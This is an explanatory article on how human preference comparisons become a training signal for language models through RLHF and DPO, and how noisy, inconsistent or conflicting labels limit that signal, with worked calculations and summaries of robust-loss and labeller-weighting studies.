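# The limits of human preference judgements as a training signal for AI

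## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, and then usually learns to imitate example answers that people have written. RLHF then shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that people choose. The result can only be as good as those choices, and people sometimes choose carelessly, disagree with one another, are swayed by polished writing, or judge work they cannot check.

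Training on human comparisons grew out of a difficulty with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and hand-written rules have loopholes. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention programs that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. In 2011 two research groups independently proposed inferring the objective from comparisons instead; the name RLHF came about a decade later. The case for comparisons is even stronger for language, because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind reply, but most people can tell which of two replies is clearer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, says a core reason comparisons work so well is that telling a good answer from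 a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### From a click to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and suggesting a check of a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

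The comparison is recorded as a preference label, which shows which of two answers to the same prompt an evaluator judged better. The evaluator may be a person or another AI model, called a judge. Some interfaces collect more detail. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced it to a binary signal before training. The label also omits the reason for the choice. The person may have known who held the office, or may have liked the longer and more courteous reply. The preferred answer may also be wrong, since both answers in a pair can be.

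To turn many such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that an evaluator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two points gives it an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no absolute meaning.

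The scores come from a reward model, typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the whole dataset. If 73 of 100 labels favour answer B over answer A, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(73/27), almost exactly one. Few pairs get that many labels, so the reward model has to estimate most gaps from pairs that look similar, and it can rely on the wrong similarities.

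### From a score to a changed model

The model under training is, mathematically, a policy: a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Developers want a policy with a high average reward, but they also charge it for straying from an earlier version of itself, the reference policy. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(new probability / reference probability), and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Here β is the strength of the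 update, so a larger β moves the policy further. (Many papers, theirs included, use the same letter for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse.)

This problem has an exact solution. The new policy is proportional to

reference policy × exp(β × reward)

This example uses invented numbers and three possible answers to the question about South Africa. Answer A is "Jacob Zuma", B is only "Cyril Ramaphosa", and C is "Cyril Ramaphosa" with the advice to check.

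| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.300 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.200 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.925 |

For β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by e raised to the reward gives 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing each by their total, 2.793, turns them back into probabilities. The new policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net score of 1.03. Leaving the reference policy unchanged would score 0.70, with no penalty. Always giving answer C would get the full reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39, which is lower than that of the unchanged policy.

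Now suppose that the evaluators' knowledge was out of date and the rewards were reversed, with 2 for A and 0 for C. At β = 1, the same formula gives "Jacob Zuma" a probability of 0.784. The optimisation still works correctly, since there is exactly one best policy and a sound algorithm will find it. A proof that training converges therefore doesn't show that it converges to a policy anyone wanted.

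The formula describes the goal, but developers cannot compute it directly for real language models because the denominator sums over every possible answer. They approximate the solution instead, and have long used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that has the model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the model's probabilities in small steps.

### Skipping the reward model

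Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals (1/β) × log(new probability / reference probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels and one can fit the policy directly to the labels. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. DPO and RLHF share the same optimum when Bradley–Terry holds exactly and the policy is flexible enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows why flexibility matters, using a toy case of three answers and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons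 of each pair, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 0.48. When one pair supplied fifty of sixty comparisons, that probability fell to 0.21, the lowest of the three, although the true rewards had not changed.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a different weakness. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another and a developer collects three labels, all three will agree about half the time. Bradley–Terry can match unanimous labels only with an infinite gap in score, so DPO pushes the losing answer towards probability zero, however strong the penalty. (RLHF suffers less in practice, they observe, because the reward model never fits the labels that closely.) Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and replaces the score with a win rate,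 the chance that an answer beats one drawn from the pool that supplies the comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write the resulting policy as proportional to the reference policy times exp(β × win rate). Because a win rate cannot exceed one, the penalty always limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. With two equally likely answers, unanimous labels and β = 1, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 62%.

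IPO aims for a fixed margin of improvement over the reference policy, which may be too small to reverse a strong initial preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can fit a label perfectly under IPO and still rank the rejected answer higher. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer ten to one, a policy that meets the target at β = 1 still favours that answer by about six to one.

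### Three scores for one answer

Every answer has at least three scores, and treating them as one causes much confusion. True quality is how good the answer is, human approval is how good the evaluator thinks it is, and training reward is the score the learned reward function assigns it. In RLHF, the reward model produces this last score, while in DPO it is implicit in the policy.

Errors can arise between any two of quality, approval and reward. An evaluator who has not followed South African politics may approve of a brisk, confident answer that wrongly names Jacob Zuma as president, so approval fails to match quality. Or the evaluators may all judge correctly, but on pairs where the better answer happens to be longer. The reward model then learns to score length, and reward fails to match approval. Reward can also fail to match quality when no human judgement is involved. A program that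 gives full marks to any answer containing the word "Ramaphosa" will give them to "Ramaphosa has never been president". Even gaps that are small on average can do harm. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation concentrates on whichever answers the reward overrates, so a reward model that predicts held-out labels well can still be a poor target for optimisation. Researchers use the term "overoptimisation" for the stage at which reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

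Human approval can diverge from quality for several reasons, and collecting more labels helps with some more than others. Labellers sometimes choose the wrong option by accident. If these errors are independent and not too common, enough labels on the same pair will outnumber them. Labellers also disagree because they have different preferences. Neither side is mistaken, and more labels only measure the split more precisely. Bias pushes many labellers the same way. For example, drinkers who have seen the price tags rate more expensive wine higher, and asking more of them makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Finally, labellers may be unable to tell which answer is right and pick the more convincing one, like a driver choosing between two mechanics' explanations of an engine noise. Asking other drivers will not help much, but asking a third mechanic might.

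A fitted score does not distinguish between different causes of the same preference rate. A rate of 73% could come from one person who wavers, from a population in which 73% firmly prefer one answer and 27% firmly prefer the other, or from a crowd that has mostly been misled in the same way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the share of people who would choose the answer, so all of the randomness comes from who is asked. Liu and colleagues note that the standard reward model instead implicitly assumes that all evaluators share a single preference mechanism, though the arithmetic is the same under both interpretations.

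### What the target could be

A label can be wrong only relative to a target, and people may mean quite different things by an "alignment target". One possible target is the evaluator's considered judgement, meaning what they would choose with enough time and the relevant facts. This is the natural standard for calling a hasty label a mistake, but it assumes that the evaluator has a stable judgement. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert doubts that evaluators always do, since preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

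The target could also be an aggregate over people, in which case someone has to decide which people to include and how to combine their preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) puts the question of whose feedback it is first among the problems of RLHF. Liu and colleagues list four possible targets: an average over everyone, the preference of a subgroup, a personal reward for each user, and a compromise that is robust across groups. They consider choosing among these more basic than fitting any richer model.

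The target could instead be a fact, such as who holds an office. A majority for "Jacob Zuma" would then be evidence only about the people who chose that answer. In the South African pair, one binary label covers both the name, which is a matter of fact, and the advice to check a recent source, which is a matter of taste.

Developers now often write down their intentions for a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training, the stage after text prediction, as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a published document. Such a document makes the goal more specific, but a person or a model still has to judge which of two answers fits it better.

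### Human labels in 2026

Human labels are now used alongside two other signals, AI feedback and checkable rewards. In AI feedback, a model compares the answers. In Constitutional AI, an early and influential version, the model's choices between two answers train the reward model as human labels would. For checkable rewards, a program verifies a mathematical result or runs code against tests. Liu and colleagues consider these rewards a complement to human feedback, not a replacement, because a checker captures only a narrow kind of quality and cannot measure tone or helpfulness.

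People still provide preference data. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that the company engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and adds that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback may enter training, but gives no amounts for either. Human comparisons can also be used indirectly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses preference pairs to train a model that writes scoring rubrics for emotional-support conversations, rewarding the model when its rubric scores the preferred reply higher.

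According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown to outsiders, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are the HelpSteer collections from the chip maker Nvidia. Cost is part of the reason, since Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The default terms also often forbid buyers to publish the data, and companies usually keep their instructions to evaluators private. Most of what researchers can measure about human preference labels therefore comes from a handful of public datasets, and nobody outside the companies can check how closely those datasets resemble the labels the companies buy.

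## How noisy preference labels are and what the noise does

The error rate of preference labels is hard to measure because most datasets have only one label per pair and few researchers ask the same person twice. Researchers instead measure how often different people give the same label, and how often one person gives the same label on a second occasion. Both measures are indirect, since two people can agree on a wrong answer or disagree because they want different things.

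### Agreement between people

The usual estimate is that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) drew this range from disagreement rates in earlier work. Crowd workers disagreed with the reference judgement in 19–37% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. AI judges did so in 15% to about 41% of cases across several datasets, and reward models in 21–37%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the range as a fact about real-world preference data.

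The rate at which labellers disagree differs from the flip rate, ε, which is the probability that a label records the opposite of the judgement it should record. Suppose every pair has a definite right answer and two labellers each get 20% of pairs backwards, independently of each other. They are both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, so they disagree on 32%. A 32% disagreement rate between peers can therefore come from a 20% flip rate. A labeller's disagreement rate with another person equals the labeller's flip rate only if the other person makes no errors, as an ideal expert would.

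Recent figures for agreement between annotators vary a great deal with the task. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students worked from explicit written criteria for each comparison. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.701. The researchers removed 15% of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus, which makes the dataset look less noisy than the judgements that produced it.

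Much apparent disagreement comes from pairs that at least one person finds too close to call. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons (uncertainty range 30–58%, because the sample was small) and preferred opposite ideas on only 10%. In the other 46%, one of them saw a tie and the other did not. Many preference datasets don't allow ties. If the undecided person had to choose and tossed a coin, the two would prefer opposite ideas in about half of those cases.

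A high agreement figure can be just as misleading. On one yes-or-no check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. Both said yes to almost everything, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by computing (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), and was −0.01 here. When the annotators instead picked all the acceptable replies to each of 400 situations, they chose exactly the same set in 62% of them.

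### Agreement with oneself

Asking the same person twice rules out differences between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal memories and the other did not. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", compared with 58.6% for "slightly better".

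The 68% comes from 75 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some participants may also have changed their minds for good reasons. If the flip model holds, the same arithmetic as for two labellers converts the 68% to a flip rate of 20%, and the figures for "much better" and "slightly better" to about 15% and 29%. These conversions are rough, partly because a switch to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat.

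The conversion also helps interpret reward models' accuracy scores. At a flip rate of 20%, a person's two labels match 68% of the time, but a perfect predictor of the underlying preference would match a single label 80% of the time, because the label is noisy and the prediction isn't. A reward model can therefore predict people's labels better than their own earlier labels do. It can exceed 80% on such data only by learning the errors.

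AI judges seem to agree with one another more often than humans do. In *TaP*, they agreed on more than 90% of comparisons, and in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two of them agreed exactly on 82%, nearly twice the human figure. But individual judges are not fully consistent. When the researchers reversed the order in which a judge saw two research ideas, its verdicts changed less often on novelty and feasibility than on significance and clarity.

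Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always gives its most probable verdict also repeats its mistakes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two locally run judges for self-consistency and for agreement with nine human raters. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them could hardly explain a large gap between their scores and the judges'. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge that saw the user's memories correctly predicted only 59.6% of clear preferences, close to the score for always guessing the more common choice. The automatic evaluators chose the personalised answer much more often than the users did. A shared error like this raises the evaluators' agreement with each other.

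### Labels with no preference behind them

The flip model assumes that a preference exists and that the label can record it wrongly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that often no such preference exists, and borrow two ideas from behavioural science to explain why. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse wrote about the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival" than when they read "10% mortality".

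A model can learn nothing from a non-attitude, but someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. They add a third problem that no repeat test can detect. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply that reading with perfect consistency.

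Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people scored items from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the collection of conversations from 75 countries, they looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. They then examined 44 of these cases in which the exchange was identical. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" Four looked like careless reading. All 44 were chosen because the scores conflicted, so these shares don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

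In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the raters also rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

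That last figure shows how much the verdict depends on whose ratings count, but not that the new verdicts are better. Part of the link between consistency and severity may be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself by 15 points. The framing test used only seven pairs of prompts. Both datasets consist of scores, which may be less stable than choices between two answers shown side by side.

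Ghafouri and colleagues aim their argument at value-laden or ambiguous questions. They expect many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, to reflect stable preferences. They leave open how common unstable preferences are in other datasets, most of which contain no repeated items, and whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Screening for these raters would also be difficult, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

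### What random flips do to a preference rate

Suppose that a share p of error-free labels would favour answer A over answer B, and that each label then flips with probability ε regardless of its content. A recorded label favours A if it should have and did not flip, or if it should not have and did:

observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Suppose the true preference rate p is 0.8 and each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.25. The observed rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.65. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of the preference rate, log(p / (1 − p)), so the flips reduce the gap from 1.39 to 0.62.

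Rearranging the formula shows why the order survives:

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, the right-hand side keeps its sign, so the better-liked answer still wins the majority. Its lead shrinks, in this example from 30 points above an even split to 15. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many. About 11 clean labels or 44 noisy ones are needed for the lead to be two standard errors above an even split. In general, noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 / (1 − 2ε)². *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for the number of labels its corrected version of DPO needs, under simplifying assumptions about the policy.

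| Flip rate ε | Observed rate when p = 0.8 | Score gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 100 |

Smaller score gaps produce a policy that favors the better answer less strongly. If two answers start out equally likely and β = 1, training on the clean labels gives a policy that picks the better answer 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the noisy labels. A developer could compensate by weakening the KL penalty, which means raising β, the strength of the update, to 1.39 / 0.62 ≈ 2.24, but that value is right only for this pair. At the same flip rate, a pair with a true rate of 0.6 needs a β of 2.02 and a pair with a true rate of 0.95 needs 3.04, because flips shrink the score gap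 proportionally more when the preference is strong.

Uneven compression also means that the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits the labels. If the model holds exactly and people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, they prefer A to C 94% of the time. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels changes these rates to 65%, 65% and 72%. In log-odds, the gaps between A and B and between B and C now add up to 1.24, but the gap between A and C is 0.95. No set of three scores fits all three rates, so the fitted scores will depend on which pairs have the most labels.

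### When more labellers help

Collecting several labels for each pair reduces random error. If five people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 people the figure is about 98%.

Now suppose the errors overlap because one pair in five contains a trap, such as a fluent answer with a mistake few people notice. Each labeller gets 10% of the trap pairs right and 85% of the others, so individual accuracy is still 70%. The majority of five is now right 78% of the time, and adding labellers cannot raise that above 80%, because the majority goes wrong on almost every trap. Nobody could tell the two groups apart from individual accuracy alone.

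### Correcting the training loss

If ε is known, one can undo the flips with p = (observed rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which turns 0.65 back into 0.8. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues build the same correction into DPO. Let m be the reward that the policy implicitly assigns to the chosen answer minus the reward it assigns to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO minimises L(m) = −log σ(m). If the label were reversed, the loss would be L(−m). The debiased loss combines the two:

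[(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.25 this loss is 1.5 L(m) − 0.5 L(−m). A correct label, which occurs three quarters of the time, contributes that amount, and a flipped label contributes 1.5 L(−m) − 0.5 L(m). Their weighted average is exactly L(m), the loss on the clean label. In effect, each training step follows the recorded label more aggressively than DPO would. This is worse for flipped labels but better for correct ones, which are the majority.

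This correction requires a value for ε, which cannot be determined from labels on a single pair. An observed rate of 65% fits a true rate of 80% with 25% flips, a true rate of 65% with no flips, or a unanimous preference with 35% flips. If the true rate is 80% with 25% flips, a developer who assumes 30% flips will calculate a rate of 87.5%. Under the same assumption, any observed rate above 70% gives a corrected rate above 100%, which is impossible. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their proofs and tune it in practice. Repeated labels could help to estimate it, if the second label is independent of the first and the person has not changed their mind.

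A simpler alternative, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one: (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m). This equals the average DPO loss after flipping the labels again at rate ε, so it makes the policy more cautious but shrinks the gaps further. In an experiment on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues scored the generated reviews for positive sentiment, with a maximum of 1. After 1,000 steps, conservative DPO scored 0.83, ordinary DPO 0.88 and the debiased loss 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean data. The conditions suited the debiased loss, because the team had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and had flipped labels uniformly.

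*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to know ε by using losses for which L(m) + L(−m) is a constant K. When labels are flipped at rate ε, the expected loss becomes (1 − 2ε) L(m) + εK, which has the same minimum point as the clean loss for any ε below 1/2. However, such losses recover only which answer is better, not by how much. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough to improve on the reference policy, but the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward differences.

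Wang and colleagues instead fit the policy to the probability of the noisy label. Their loss is −log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], where a = ε / (1 − ε). It almost ignores pairs that the policy ranks strongly against the label, on the assumption that these are often mislabelled. They prove that overestimating ε does no harm, which would make choosing it much easier. But the proof assumes that the true preference on every pair is certain. If people really split 80 to 20 on a pair and the true flip rate is 10%, the observed rate is 74%, and a developer who assumes 30% flips will treat the pair as unanimous.

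### Experiments with added noise

To measure how label noise affects a trained model, Gao and colleagues trained a large reward model, treated its labels as correct, and corrupted them before using them to train a smaller model with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the smaller model's win rate against the version before DPO by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the calculation that the number of labels needed rises from 25 times the clean amount at ε = 0.4 to 100 times at 0.45. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise. A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the harm from noise, but filtering out low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

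Gao and colleagues also found that the kind of noise made little difference. They compared uniform flips, flips that were more likely when two answers had similar scores, and flips caused by random errors in each answer's score. None of these favoured a recognisable type of answer. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips that favoured shorter answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with some labels flipped in one of these two ways. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that the trained model ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels.

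| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point. Flipping 10% by length lowered it by almost twelve, to barely better than guessing. Accuracy under length-based flips then rises as the flip rate goes from 10% to 20%, so the individual numbers are imprecise, but the gap between the two kinds of noise is much larger than that rise. The flip formula may explain the gap. An average flip rate of 10% can mean that every pair has a 10% chance of flipping, or that a recognisable tenth of the pairs always flips. In the second case, ε is above one half for those pairs, so the factor (1 − 2ε)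 is negative and training on their labels pushes the model towards the wrong order. The model can also learn "shorter is better" and apply that rule to other pairs.

Dr. DPO did better than DPO under random flips but fell below chance once 20% of labels were flipped based on length. A method by Cho and colleagues gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters. It did better than Dr. DPO with 20% length-based flips, at 58.3%, but fell to 52.0% with 40%. It is also poor at detecting bad labels. In a run with 20% random flips, only 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of the data were flipped.

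### Why the robust losses disagree

Even when labels are flipped at random, experiments have given conflicting results about which corrections work. The next table gives win rates, in per cent, from two studies that trained Llama models of about three billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset and used an AI judge to score the answers. The studies measured wins against different opponents, so win rates can be compared only within a study.

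| Study | Method | 0% added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Debiased DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Symmetric (sigmoid) loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Debiased DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 |
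| Wang and colleagues | Their noisy-label loss | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

The debiased loss made no difference in Nishimori and colleagues' earlier study, even though they gave it the true rate of added flips. In Wang and colleagues' later study, it recovered most of what DPO lost. One likely reason is tuning, since Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, while Nishimori and colleagues used the same KL penalty for all of them. The correction may also have been too weak because it accounted only for the added flips. If 20% of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would bring the total to 32%, since some flips would repair earlier errors.

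Errors in the original labels would also explain why robust losses sometimes win when nobody has added any noise. The clearest case is the summarisation task that Wang and colleagues ran with the same model. With no added flips, DPO had a win rate of 72.2%, the debiased loss 85.9% and their own loss 86.3%. They interpret such gains as evidence that the original labels are noisy. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) provides independent support. It found that a separate reward model often disagreed with the labels in two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, though that reward model also makes errors.

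But IPO, which doesn't model flipped labels, reached 86.5% on the same summaries. Its fixed margin limits overfitting when a few labels happen to agree, which would help even if every label were accurate and people simply disagreed. The robust losses also change how strongly each pair affects training, which can act like a different learning rate or KL penalty. And on Anthropic's dataset, IPO's win rate rose from 85.6% to 89.3% after the researchers flipped a fifth of the labels. Removing noise cannot explain that increase, so either the extra flips reduced overfitting or the results vary by several points for other reasons. A better test would be to carefully relabel the pairs that a robust loss discounts and see whether the original labels were wrong.

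### Weighting labellers by reliability

When several people label each pair, error can also be estimated from how often they agree. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) start with provisional guesses about whether the true preference on each pair is A, B or a tie. They use these guesses to estimate how often each labeller reports each verdict, given the true one. They then revise the guesses, giving more weight to labellers who seem accurate, and repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. A labeller's reliability is the average chance of reporting the true verdict, so random guessing among the three options would score about 0.33.

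On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 labellers, the labellers' average reliability was 0.646. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so they may reflect too little data more than poor work. On HelpSteer2 the average was 0.617, but that dataset doesn't identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and dropped them from training. Averaging the votes classed 12% as ties.

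The method gives the remaining pairs less weight when reliable labellers disagree about them. If five equally reliable people label a pair, a standard setting gives it a weight of 0.88 for a 5–0 vote and 0.51 for a 3–2 vote. The contested pair still counts for more than half as much as the unanimous one.

The gains were mostly modest. For a Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a stronger model from the Qwen family, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by about one point and the Arena-Hard score fell by one. The largest improvements came with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that uses no reference policy and had done very badly on HelpSteer2. Dropping the pairs that labellers had marked as low-confidence, which requires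 no estimate of reliability, gave DPO part of its Arena-Hard gain, raising the score to 45.2%.

The calculation assumes that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. But under this assumption, a labeller who consistently prefers brief answers in a group that mostly likes long ones will get a low reliability score and lose influence over the final labels, even if they make no mistakes.

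## What one reward can represent when people disagree

People disagree on some factual questions, just as they disagree on whether answers should be brief or long. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. Some people date it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, more than one answer had the approval of at least two of the three people.

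That figure is weaker evidence of conflicting values than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent judgements at that rate would put about 80% of prompts in the same category. A 2024 youth survey that Chua and colleagues cite is better evidence. It found that 49% favoured continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment.

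The examples below assume that everyone has a stable ranking and reports it without error, although real answers are often less stable than that.

### A majority favourite in second place

Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other two. But A's average win rate is (0.51 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.51, while B's is (0.49 + 1) / 2 = 0.745 and C's is (0.49 + 0) / 2 = 0.245. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

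| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
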